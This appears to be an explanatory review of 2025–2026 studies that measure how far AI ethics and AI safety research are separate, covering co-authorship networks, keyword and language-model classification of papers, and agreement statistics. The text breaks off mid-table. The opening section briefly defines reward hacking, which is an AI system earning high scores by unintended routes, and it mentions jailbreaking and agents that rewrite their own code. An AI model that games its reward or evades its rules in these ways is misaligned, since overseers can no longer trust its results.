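# Mapping the Separation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety Research

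## The two literatures and the tools used to map them

AI ethics and AI safety are two fields of research on how artificial intelligence can go wrong. AI ethics researchers study the harms that AI systems cause people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable. AI safety researchers study how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to prevent misuse, loss of human control and catastrophe. The two fields overlap considerably in subject matter but differ in their founding texts, meeting places and some of their vocabulary. Since 2025, several researchers have tried to measure how separate they are.

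AI ethics researchers typically ask about systems already in use, such as whether a face recognition program works equally well for everyone, or whether a person denied a loan by an algorithm can find out why and challenge the decision. A standard example is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph and found that accuracy depended on the combination of skin type and gender. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) traces the field to empirical work of this kind on face analysis, health care and search. It calls the field's outlook sociotechnical, meaning that it attributes harm to how and where people build and use a system, not to the model alone.

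In AI safety the typical question looks ahead to more capable systems. Will a system pursue the goal its designers had in mind? Can people supervise it once it is better at the task than they are? Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, begin the field's history with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the risk that a superintelligent machine would end humanity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, turned that worry into an engineering agenda with five items:

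- negative side effects, or damage a system does on the way to its goal;
- reward hacking, where a system earns a high score by a route its designers did not intend;
- scalable oversight, the supervision of work too large or too difficult for people to check in full;
- safe exploration, or learning by trial and error without disastrous errors;
- robustness to distributional shift, meaning good behaviour in conditions unlike those of training.

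Some safety topics have close counterparts in AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller pair interpretability, safety researchers' attempt to see how a model works internally, with ethicists' demand for transparency, and scalable oversight with accountability. The fields differ more in how they diagnose problems. If a medical chatbot gives worse advice to some patients than to others, safety researchers tend to suspect a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to ask whose interests the objective represented.

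AI ethics has its own conferences. The main one is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) treats as the central venue for this research. FAccT and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) both began in 2018. The field also has institutes outside universities, such as Data & Society and the Distributed AI Research Institute.

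Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research data project, adds in *How we define AI safety tools* that the field has no authoritative journal and no single category in the leading paper repositories, so anyone who maps it must first define it. Peer-reviewed safety papers go mostly to the large machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI), which also publish ethics papers. Much other work comes out as preprints and blog posts. The sources include companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, nonprofits such as Redwood Research, university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Much of the discussion takes place on two web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment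 Forum.

People ask whether the fields are separate because attention, money and political will are limited. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that tension between the two affects which risks governments and firms address, and that researchers who work on the same problem in isolation miss chances to learn from each other. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, are suspicious of the question, arguing that opinion about AI is too varied to fit into two camps and that describing it that way makes it harder for people to trust each other and collaborate. They also recommend testing contested claims empirically where possible. Researchers can test whether the fields are separate once they have settled what "separate" means.

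### Four kinds of separation

Separation between AI ethics and AI safety research can mean at least four things: researchers in the two fields may not write papers together, may not cite each other's papers, may publish in different places, or may use different words and work on different topics. A study can measure any one of these, but its result is a poor predictor of the others.

For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe trained in AI ethics, and Dev, Eva and Finn trained in AI safety. Each pair within a field writes one paper together, which makes six papers. All six appear at the same conference and are about how a chatbot should explain its refusals. Each cites one ethics paper and one safety paper.

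Suppose instead that Ana writes with Dev, Ben with Eva, and Chloe with Finn. Each pair writes one paper on bias in hiring software for FAccT and one on reward hacking for ICML. Each paper cites only the other two on its subject.

| | Separate teams, shared subject | Mixed teams, separate subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Co-author ties between the fields | 0 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| References between the fields | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
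| Conferences | one, shared | two, with no overlap |
| Words and topics | nearly the same | different |

Someone who looked only at co-authorship would report a complete split in the left column and complete union in the right. Someone who compared abstracts would report the reverse, and neither would have made a mistake. (The right column hides a further difficulty. Anyone who sorts authors by what they publish, and not by training, would call all six people mixed, and would then find no ties between pure ethics authors and pure safety authors to count.)

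Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citation because a joint paper is direct evidence of collaboration, while a citation is a noisy, one-way sign of influence. A group of social science doctoral students made the same choice for *What holds AI safety together?*, a forum post on collaboration within AI safety, partly because citations are more ambiguous. Their concern about citations seems right, since a reference list doesn't show whether a paper builds on a source or rebuts it. But co-authorship misses influence that doesn't lead to a joint paper, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. A safety researcher could read FAccT papers every week, change her mind because of them, and never write with anyone who publishes there. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instead grade how each paper treats the other field, so a passing mention counts differently from a sustained argument.

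### Reading a network

A co-authorship network is a graph built from a set of papers. Each author is a node, drawn as a point, and an edge, drawn as a line, joins two authors who have written a paper together. A paper with *n* authors adds an edge for every pair, or *n*(*n* − 1)/2 edges, so a paper with ten authors adds 45.

Long author lists can therefore dominate a network, and weighting the edges is one way to reduce this effect. *What holds AI safety together?* gives each edge from a paper with *n* authors a weight of 1/√(*n* − 1), which is 1 for a two-author paper and 1/3 for a ten-author one. Roytburg and Miller instead weight each edge by how many papers the two researchers have written together. They also build a second network in which nodes are papers and edges are shared authors.

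The simplest measure of such a graph is homophily, which in these studies means the share of ties that join members of the same field. The shortest path between two authors is the route with the fewest edges, or hops. If Ana has written with Ben and Ben with Dev, but Ana and Dev have never written together, they are two hops apart. Roytburg and Miller also use a weighted version, in which the length of an edge is one divided by the number of joint papers. Two hops with four joint papers each have a total length of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, which is shorter than a direct tie based on one paper, whose length is 1. A bridge author is one who lies on many of the shortest paths between the two fields.

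Some clustering would appear even if people chose their co-authors at random. A null model is a randomised version of the data that shows what value a measure would take by chance. Roytburg and Miller use two. The first keeps the graph fixed and shuffles the labels "safety" and "ethics" among its nodes. The second rewires the edges at random but preserves each node's number of ties. They repeat the randomisation 1,000 times and count how often the random value exceeds the value in the real data.

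The six invented researchers show why this matters. With three people in each field, shuffling the labels leaves 40 percent of ties inside a field on average. With five people in one field and one in the other, the average is 67 percent. A homophily of 67 percent would therefore be well above chance in the balanced group but exactly at chance in the lopsided one. Even a result above chance is limited evidence, because in a large network a small gap is enough to beat the null model, and the test doesn't identify causes.

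### Comparing texts and checking labels

The crudest way to compare what two fields write about is to count words. Silva and Oduro give a reason for caution: "alignment" can refer to lining up images or to human values, and "bias" can be statistical or social. An embedding gets around part of this problem. It is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and the model's training makes the lists similar when the meanings are similar. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

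cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, with lists of only two numbers, (1, 0) and (1, 1) score about 0.71, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compare whole fields by pairing every ethics paper with every safety paper from the same year and averaging the similarities. This average can rise because a few papers have become nearly identical or because all of them have become slightly more similar, and readers can't tell which from the average alone. They treat their embedding maps as a starting point for closer reading because they consider the maps too coarse for detailed conclusions.

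Every comparison also depends on somebody, or some model, deciding which papers belong to which field. Two judges will not always agree, and two judges who guess will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the guessing. If *p*ₒ is the share of papers on which the judges agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Say two judges each label 50 papers out of 100 as safety and agree on 86 of the 100. Chance would give them 50 percent, and κ is 0.72. If each labels 90 papers as safety and they again agree on 86, chance would give them 82 percent, and κ drops to 0.22. On the conventional scale that Silva and Oduro use, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and values from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. They also warn about the effect in the second case: when one label dominates, kappa can be low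 even though the judges rarely disagree.

### The maps so far

Direct comparisons of the two fields date from 2025 and 2026. In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller published a network analysis of co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. In March 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh published a comparison, later revised, of the titles, abstracts and full texts of 3,555 papers from FAccT, AIES, safety laboratories and individual safety researchers. In November 2026, Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Their main concern is where research on anti-Black harm ends up.

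Most earlier mappings covered only one field, more often safety than ethics. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) counted publications and found a marked increase from 2015. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review, analyses which terms stand out in safety abstracts and which occur together. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) grouped papers by their citation links for *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* concluded that the field was growing fast but was still a very small part of AI research. On the ethics side, Laufer and colleagues studied FAccT's papers from 2018 to 2021 using a citation network and a topic model, which sorts texts by the words that tend to occur together. They also surveyed people connected with the conference.

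In *What holds AI safety together?*, over 95 percent of the authors belong to a single connected network, but the students chose the 200 papers behind it to represent the safety canon. The result is evidence of cohesion within AI safety, but it doesn't show whether ethics researchers would join the same network or form their own. CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* came closer to a comparison by tracking terms from both traditions, grouped as "trustworthy AI", across clusters of AI research, but it did not compare two groups of researchers. Roytburg and Miller describe their study as the first large-scale quantitative evidence of the divide, and none of these earlier maps contradicts that claim.

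## How papers are sorted into ethics or safety

Roytburg and Miller sorted papers into ethics or safety by keyword, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh by where each paper came from, and Silva and Oduro with a language model. The three methods often classify the same paper differently, enough to change how large one field looks relative to the other.

### Keywords, then a language-model filter

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025. The papers come from twelve venues: the four large machine learning conferences, five language processing venues, FAccT, AIES, and the Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). They included workshops, demos and tutorials that appeared in the proceedings but left out preprints, partly to avoid counting the same paper twice. The 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML are missing because the databases they used did not yet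 cover them.

They then drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of each field, and two graduate researchers, one from each side, reviewed the lists. The safety terms run from "reward hacking" and "existential risk" to "interpretability", "out-of-distribution" and "validation". The ethics terms include "algorithmic fairness", "hate speech", "copyright" and "transparency". A paper that matched at least one term went on to the next stage. (The appendix prints only about 80 terms for each field, so anyone who wants to rerun the search will need the code that Roytburg and Miller released with the version in the 2026 conference proceedings.)

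"Mapping the Separation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety Research" tested its keywords on 225 hand-labelled papers: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 on neither. The keywords caught 90.7 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers. They also caught many papers wrongly, with a false-positive rate of 41.3 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics.

Neither pair of figures is a good guide to the full corpus. The safety and ethics papers in the test came from the same surveys as the keywords, so they were unusually easy to find. The false-positive rates are puzzling because the unrelated papers came from NeurIPS, and if 41 percent of such papers matched a safety term, the search should have passed at least that share of the conference's papers. It passed 1,970 of 15,407, or 13 percent. If most of the errors were instead ethics papers that matched safety terms and safety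 papers that matched ethics terms, far more of the final corpus should have matched both lists than the 9.5 percent that did.

Roytburg and Miller thought the first stage made too many errors, so they added a second. They gave the title and abstract of each matching paper to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, and asked whether the paper's main contribution was in AI ethics or AI safety. In the prompt, they defined safety as the technical work of making advanced systems robust, reliable and well behaved, and ethics as the study of AI's social, moral and philosophical implications. They also instructed the model to reject papers that merely apply AI to another subject, as well as datasets and surveys that add nothing new to either field.

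This filter cut the candidates from 11,831 to 6,442. (The counts for individual conferences add up to 11,746, so the 11,831 figure seems to contain a small error.) It removed a much larger share of papers at some venues than at others. It kept 602 of 613 candidates from ICLR and 406 of 449 from ICML, but only 1,038 of 1,970 from NeurIPS, which publishes similar research. At the language processing venues it kept 2,156 of 6,174.

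Two annotators then checked 120 of the filter's decisions. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the annotators, and agreement of 0.91 and 0.94 between each annotator and the model. The first figure appears to be raw agreement rather than kappa, because the annotators agreed on 111 of the 120 papers, which is exactly 92.5 percent. If about half the papers belonged in the corpus, chance agreement would be 50 percent and the real kappa would be 0.85, which is still high. But the annotators judged only whether each paper belonged in the corpus, so the check is not evidence that papers later received the right field label.

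### Pure and mixed

The filter's prompt also asked Gemini to name a field for each paper. Roytburg and Miller did not use that answer for their main labels. They went back to the keywords and gave each paper a score:

score = safety matches / (safety matches + ethics matches)

A paper that matches three safety terms and one ethics term scores 3/4, or 0.75. Papers that score 1 are "pure" safety, papers that score 0 are pure ethics, and the rest, including this one, are "mixed". A paper that matches only one term can only score 1 or 0, so it is always pure. An article on discrimination in lending whose abstract contains "interpretability" and no other listed term would count as pure safety, even if Gemini had classified it as ethics.

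A paper is therefore more likely to be mixed the more keywords its abstract contains. Suppose, unrealistically, that each match is equally likely to come from either list. A paper with *k* matches would then be mixed with probability 1 − 2^(1 − *k*), which is 0 for one match, 1/2 for two and 3/4 for three. Real papers lean towards one field, so the true probabilities would be lower, but they would still rise with the number of matches. A low share of mixed papers could mean that few papers combine the fields or that most abstracts contain only one or two of the listed terms. Roytburg and Miller don't report how many matches a typical paper had, so readers can't tell these explanations apart.

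They scored each author by combining the scores of all of that person's papers in the corpus. The table gives their results, and the column for authors with one paper is calculated by subtraction.

| | Papers | All authors | Authors with one paper | Authors with two or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure safety | 2,874 (44.6%) | 9,634 (46.5%) | 8,401 (52.1%) | 1,233 (27.0%) |
| Pure ethics | 2,959 (45.9%) | 7,264 (35.1%) | 6,261 (38.8%) | 1,003 (22.0%) |
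| Mixed | 609 (9.5%) | 3,792 (18.3%) | 1,464 (9.1%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |
| Total | 6,442 | 20,690 | 16,126 | 4,564 |

Only 9 percent of authors with one paper are mixed, against 51 percent of those with two or more. Some of this difference is automatic, because someone with one pure safety paper and one pure ethics paper counts as mixed, as does someone with nine pure safety papers and a tenth that mentions copyright. So an author can be mixed without having done interdisciplinary work. But the figure is still evidence against the idea that active researchers stay on one side, since at least half of them have used the vocabulary of both fields. It also matters for homophily, because Roytburg and Miller built their author network only from people with two or more papers.

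### Sorting by origin

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh selected ethics papers by venue rather than judging them individually. Their ethics corpus contains all 1,775 papers published since 2018 at AIES (833) and FAccT (942). Safety has no equivalent conference, so they assembled a corpus of 1,780 papers. They started with the collection behind their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, and added papers from 35 laboratories and other organisations, and from individual researchers named in previous surveys. They gathered these papers through July 9, 2025, and included preprints because much safety research is never peer reviewed.

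The earlier review's idea of safety carried over into the new corpus. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh set out to show that AI safety is wider than preventing human extinction. They worried that equating the two would exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons and turn people who doubt the predictions of extinction against safety measures in general.

They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also required a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. The search ended in November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added 117. They then read titles, abstracts and finally full texts, and kept 383 papers after discarding those that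 were not mainly about AI, those whose stated motivation included no clear need for safe AI, and those whose lessons applied only to one narrow use.

They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning errors that a model makes when its data are corrupted or unusual. Next came lack of monitoring, which covers work on understanding opaque models, followed by system misspecification, lack of control enforcement, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks and changing data. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, which includes cases such as an agent that can rewrite its own code.

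That result is partly a product of the search. Searching the machine learning literature for "robust" turns up many papers on noise and outliers, some of them about random forests and other methods much older than chatbots. But the two researchers discarded six papers in seven, and every paper they kept gave safety as a reason for the work. The review is good evidence that many engineers regard such problems as safety problems, but weaker evidence about what the people usually called "the AI safety community" work on, since it leaves out their forums and most of their preprints.

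Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added papers from 35 organisations to fill this gap. Some of these organisations are specialists, such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Others, including DeepMind, Google Research, Meta and the Quebec research institute Mila, publish on nearly every part of AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh applied the earlier review's criteria to the new papers but still included some surprising ones. Their safety corpus contains *Consistency Models*, an OpenAI paper about generating images quickly, which they filed under malicious deepfakes, and *Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning at Scale*, which is about a training method.

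Sorting papers by origin makes it easier to compare their language fairly. If researchers sort papers by the words they contain, some of the differences in wording they find between the two groups will come from the keywords used to sort them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh avoid this problem on the ethics side, where a FAccT paper counts as ethics even if it is about jailbreaking (getting a chatbot to break its rules).

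The drawback is that this method treats venue and field as the same thing. Ethics papers at NeurIPS or ACL enter neither corpus unless one of the chosen laboratories or researchers wrote them, in which case they may count as safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the division into two fields is a simplifying assumption. They leave out "sociotechnical AI safety", a recent effort to bring social science into safety research, because they consider its meaning unclear. They report kappas only for engagement modes, a later step, and not for the field labels. One author labelled the risks and mitigation strategies in both corpora without an independent check.

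### One class for every paper

Silva and Oduro collected main-track papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They left out workshops, dataset tracks and the Findings series, a secondary outlet for language processing papers, but included the 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML. After they dropped 54 papers without a usable abstract, 69,290 remained. They used a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open language model, to put each paper into exactly one of four classes:

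- **AI ethics:** harms that AI systems cause to people and groups.
- **AI safety:** work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe.
- **Reliability and explainable AI:** robustness, uncertainty and explanation for narrow or already deployed models.
- **General machine learning:** everything else.

The third class, which makes the biggest difference, holds much of the work that *AI Safety for Everyone* counts as safety. Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition of safety because AI companies use a similar one to decide which risks should trigger action. They accept that this choice shapes some of their results. For instance, their rules normally class research on social bias as ethics, so the finding that research on race falls under ethics is "partly true by construction". They therefore test their main claims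 with measures that don't depend on a paper's class, such as the words an abstract uses for the harm it studies.

In the first stage, the researchers told the model to choose ethics or safety whenever it was unsure, because a later check could remove a paper but not bring one back. This produced 8,374 candidates, 5,202 in ethics and 3,172 in safety. In the second stage, another version of the model reread each candidate with a longer prompt and rated whether the ethics or safety concern was a side note, one of two equal goals, or the main goal. The researchers removed the papers where it was a side note, about a fifth of the ethics candidates and nearly a third of the safety candidates, which left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. The second model could record that it disagreed with a paper's class, but it could not change the class.

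To test the labels, Silva and Oduro reran both stages on samples with Gemma 4, an open model from Google. In the first stage, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98 percent of the time (kappa 0.89) and on which of the four classes it belonged to 95 percent of the time (kappa 0.85). Agreement was weaker in the second stage, at 85 percent of papers with a kappa of only 0.46 (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.61).

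Silva and Oduro attribute the low value to an imbalance between the labels, since 77 percent of candidates pass the second stage. Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement is less affected by this imbalance, is 0.79.

Their explanation is correct but accounts for only part of the drop. If both models had passed 77 percent of papers, chance agreement would have been about 65 percent and kappa about 0.58. A kappa of 0.46 with 85 percent agreement implies chance agreement of about 72 percent, which means Gemma must have passed roughly nine in ten papers. Gemma seems to have had a looser standard, and nearly all the disagreements must have been over papers that it would have kept. Using Gemma's decisions would have added more than a thousand papers to the final set.

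Some evidence favours the stricter standard. One of the two authors reviewed 34 of these disagreements and agreed with the study's own model in 29. On the first stage, the same author agreed with Gemma in 18 of 30 cases. In all 18, the study had kept a paper it should have dropped, which is the kind of error the second stage is meant to fix. These are one person's judgements, made with the same definitions the models received, and they don't cover papers that both models got wrong.

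### Why the counts differ

Roytburg and Miller's final corpus has 6,442 papers and Silva and Oduro's has 6,408, but the similarity in size is a coincidence. Roytburg and Miller's has roughly equal numbers of pure safety and pure ethics papers (2,874 and 2,959), while Silva and Oduro's has almost two ethics papers for every safety paper. Much of this difference comes from five topics.

| Topic | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro |
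| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | safety keyword | safety, if it gives general insight into how models work |
| Explainability | safety keyword | usually reliability; ethics if the explanations are for people whom a decision affects |
| Robustness | safety keyword | reliability for narrow vision models; safety for language models and agents |
| Privacy | ethics keyword | ethics for privacy-preserving methods; safety for attacks that extract data from language models |
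| Social bias in language models | ethics keyword | ethics, unless the paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models |

Silva and Oduro made a direct comparison by looking for Roytburg and Miller's papers in their own corpus. Among the venues that both studies cover, they could match 4,317 of 5,446 papers by title, venue and year. The next table shows where their first-stage model had put them. (They list explainability separately, although Roytburg and Miller count it as safety.)

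| Label from Roytburg and Miller | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two studies largely agree about which papers count as ethics, but they agree on only slightly more than a quarter of the safety papers. Agreement also varies by venue. Silva and Oduro placed 96.6 percent of the matched FAccT papers in either ethics or safety, but only 37.3 percent of the matched NeurIPS papers.

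Silva and Oduro attribute the gap to definitions, but these explain less than half of it. Their reliability class includes the robustness and explainability papers that Roytburg and Miller call safety. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller call safety, Silva and Oduro put about 1,370 in other classes, with about 600 in general machine learning, 580 in reliability and 180 in ethics.

Silva and Oduro say that this last group uses safety vocabulary in another sense. In "conservative reinforcement learning", for example, "conservative" describes a cautious training method and has nothing to do with protecting people. If they are right, Gemini included hundreds of irrelevant papers. Yet Roytburg and Miller's annotators agreed with more than 90 percent of the Gemini decisions they checked. The two prompts may have set different criteria, since Roytburg and Miller defined safety broadly and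 listed "scalability" among its topics. Nobody has had people from both fields read a sample of the disputed papers, though that would be the obvious way to settle the matter.

Most papers in Silva and Oduro's safety class have no match in Roytburg and Miller's corpus, so the class is also not a subset of Roytburg and Miller's safety class. Silva and Oduro's first stage put 3,172 papers in the safety class, and the percentages in the table imply that only about 680 of them were matched. For ethics, the first stage found 5,202 papers, of which about 1,940 were matched. In total, about 5,760 of Silva and Oduro's candidates, more than two thirds, have no match in the other corpus.

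The missing 2025 conferences explain some of the shortfall. Silva and Oduro have 8,616 papers from NeurIPS and ICML in that year, but two thirds of those would have to be about ethics or safety to explain all of it, which is implausible. Most of the other missing papers are probably ones that the keyword search missed or Gemini rejected.

Roytburg and Miller's search probably missed some privacy papers. Silva and Oduro count 949 privacy papers, more than a fifth of their ethics total. Many privacy papers concern differential privacy, a mathematical way of hiding any one person's data in a larger set. The search terms that Roytburg and Miller print include "data privacy" and "algorithmic privacy", but not "differential privacy" or the word "privacy" alone. The search would have missed an abstract that used only the technical name, unless the abstract matched some other term.

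Reclassifying a single topic can greatly change the ratio of ethics papers to safety papers. Silva and Oduro's published figures give a ratio of 1.9. If they had put the 761 interpretability papers in the reliability class, it would have been 3.0. If they had instead counted the 690 papers on representational harm and social bias as safety, it would have been 1.2, though this second change is an upper limit because some of those papers are about systems other than language models. Both alternatives are defensible. Plenty of interpretability research has no stated connection to dangerous AI, and a company that trains a chatbot not to produce racist text would probably call this safety work.

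The sorting rules affect the measured overlap between the fields even more directly. Silva and Oduro allow each paper only one class, so no paper can belong to both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assign each paper to one of two corpora, then look for overlap in the papers' content. Only Roytburg and Miller have a label for papers that belong to both fields, and their figure of 9.5 percent depends on how many of the listed terms an author happened to use in an abstract.

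## Co-authorship: how often collaboration crosses the line

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of co-author ties join two people in the same field, which they call the starkest evidence of a schism between AI safety and AI ethics. That share is far higher than a simple estimate of what chance would produce. But it depends on how the calculation treats the half of authors in the network who have used the vocabulary of both fields.

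### What a joint paper is evidence of

Besides having doubts about citations, Roytburg and Miller argue that co-authors engage fully with each other's research agendas. As best practice, they cite Newman's *Coauthorship networks and patterns of scientific collaboration* (2004), which linked co-authors in biology, physics and mathematics. *Network Effects on Scientific Collaborations* likewise treats co-authorship as a much stronger bond than citation. *Co-authorship network analysis in health research* calls co-authorship an official statement of the authors' involvement, but acknowledges a debate about how to interpret it.

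A joint paper takes months of work, far longer than the few seconds it takes to add a citation. Co-authorship is therefore good evidence that two researchers have been in contact, but because it takes so much time, its absence is weak evidence that they are isolated from each other.

Roytburg and Miller also cite a ratio of 3.2 authors to every paper as evidence that AI research is collaborative enough to produce dense networks, but the ratio doesn't show that. It is the number of different people in the corpus divided by the number of papers (20,690 / 6,442), and is high partly because 78 percent of those people appear only once. If the same people wrote more papers with each other, the network would be denser and the ratio would be lower.

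### Two networks from the same papers

Roytburg and Miller limit the author network to the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the corpus. They say that a network of all authors would be too sparse to analyse, and that its results would depend on how many one-time authors each field has.

The restriction also makes the test fairer, though they don't mention this. Someone with a single paper takes that paper's label, so two co-authors with no other papers always match. Including them would have raised homophily. But the restriction also excludes any ethicist whose only paper in the corpus was written with safety researchers, along with her ties to them.

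In the paper network, two papers are tied if the same person worked on both. The table shows the share of ties that stay within one field, among ties that involve safety, ties that involve ethics, and all ties.

| | Safety | Ethics | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Author network | 73.5% | 68.2% | 83.1% |
| Paper network | 46.5% | 61.6% | 71.2% |

These figures are the same in the preprint and in the version Roytburg and Miller published in July 2026 in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) conference. Both versions open with a picture of the paper network, but its caption gives the author figure, 83.1 percent. Anyone who takes the number from the caption will think the literature is more divided than Roytburg and Miller found.

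The paper defines homophily as either a share of ties or a share of the ties' total weight, but doesn't say which it reports. Two researchers who have written ten papers together count once under the first definition and in proportion to their joint work under the second.

### Why the overall figure exceeds both parts

Overall, 83.1 percent of co-authorship ties are within a field, which is higher than the figure for either field alone (73.5 and 68.2 percent). This is because a tie between a safety author and an ethics author counts against both fields in their separate percentages, but only once in the overall total.

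Write SS for the number of ties between two safety authors, EE for ties between two ethics authors, and SE for ties between the fields. Then

safety = SS / (SS + SE)

ethics = EE / (EE + SE)

overall = (SS + EE) / (SS + EE + SE)

The actual counts don't matter, only their proportions, so SS can be 1. For the safety figure to be 73.5 percent, SE must be 0.361. For the ethics figure to be 68.2 percent, EE must then be 0.773. The overall figure follows:

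(1 + 0.773) / (1 + 0.773 + 0.361) = 0.831

The same calculation gives 71.2 percent for the paper network, where SS is again 1, SE is 1.151 and EE is 1.846. The formulas also fit, within rounding, the eight other sets of figures that Roytburg and Miller calculated after removing the best-connected authors or papers, so they almost certainly defined the percentages this way.

Roytburg and Miller write that 73.5 percent of collaborations involving a safety researcher are with other safety specialists, which is correct if each tie counts once. The share of a typical safety researcher's co-authors who work on safety is higher, because a tie between two safety authors gives each of them a safety co-author, while a tie across the fields gives only one of them an ethics co-author. With 0.361 cross-field ties for every tie within safety, that share is 2 / (2 + 0.361), or about 85 percent. The equivalent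 share for ethics is about 81 percent. By this count, both fields appear more insular than they do in the table.

### Which authors the figure describes

The arithmetic works only if every tie joins two safety authors, two ethics authors, or one of each. Ties to mixed authors fit none of these categories, although 51 percent of the authors in the network are mixed under the keyword scoring. Roytburg and Miller presumably left those ties out, but they don't say whether they did.

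That would be a large omission. If mixed authors had as many ties as everyone else and people chose co-authors without regard to label, about three quarters of all ties would involve at least one mixed author.

The true share could be higher, because prolific authors tend to have more co-authors and are also more likely to be counted as mixed. Suppose a safety researcher never writes an ethics paper, but each of her papers has a 9.5 percent chance of matching both lists, the rate in the whole corpus. The chance that she counts as mixed is 18 percent after two papers and 63 percent after ten.

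But leaving out the mixed authors can't by itself have produced 83.1 percent. As Roytburg and Miller describe their scoring, a pure safety author's papers contain only safety terms from the list, and a pure ethics author's papers contain only ethics terms. If two such authors wrote a paper together, its terms would count towards both of their scores, and at least one of them would stop being pure. Pure safety and pure ethics authors therefore can't be co-authors, so with the mixed authors gone, homophily would be exactly 100 percent, however much the fields collaborated.

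Since about 17 percent of the ties do cross, Roytburg and Miller must have used a looser label for this calculation than the one they describe. They may have assigned each author to the side with more than half of that author's keyword matches. In that case they kept all the mixed authors, and many of the people they count as safety researchers have also used ethics vocabulary. Or they may have dropped only authors whose matches were split almost evenly. They don't give the rule in the paper, but it should be in their code.

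Either way, the figure can't support their statement that over four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". It can support the weaker claim that people who lean towards one field mostly write with people who lean the same way.

The treatment of mixed authors can greatly change measured homophily. Suppose, ignoring the two-paper minimum, that Ana writes an ethics paper with Ben and Chloe and a safety paper with Dev and Eva, and the other four publish only in their own field. The papers create six ties, four of which are Ana's. Excluding Ana leaves two ties, Ben with Chloe and Dev with Eva, and homophily is 100 percent. If she is counted as an ethics author, four of the six ties are within a field and homophily is 67 percent. The paper network has only one tie, between Ana's two papers, and homophily is zero because that tie connects the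 two fields.

### Comparing the figures with chance

Homophily of 83.1 percent would mean little if chance alone produced 80. A standard way to correct for this is the assortativity coefficient, which Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defined as

*r* = (*H* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

where *H* is the overall homophily and *C* is the homophily expected if ties ignored the fields. The formula has the same shape as Cohen's kappa. It gives 0 for random mixing and 1 when no tie crosses.

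*C* depends on how many ties each side has. Every tie has two ends, and in the author network safety authors hold 55.3 percent of the ends and ethics authors 44.7 percent. If the ends met at random, both would be safety with probability 0.553² and both would be ethics with probability 0.447². The sum is 0.506, so

*r* = (0.831 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) = 0.66

Roytburg and Miller don't report this coefficient, but their percentages are enough to calculate it for both networks.

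| | Author network | Paper network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ties within safety | 46.9% | 25.0% |
| Ties within ethics | 36.2% | 46.2% |
| Ties between the fields | 16.9% | 28.8% |
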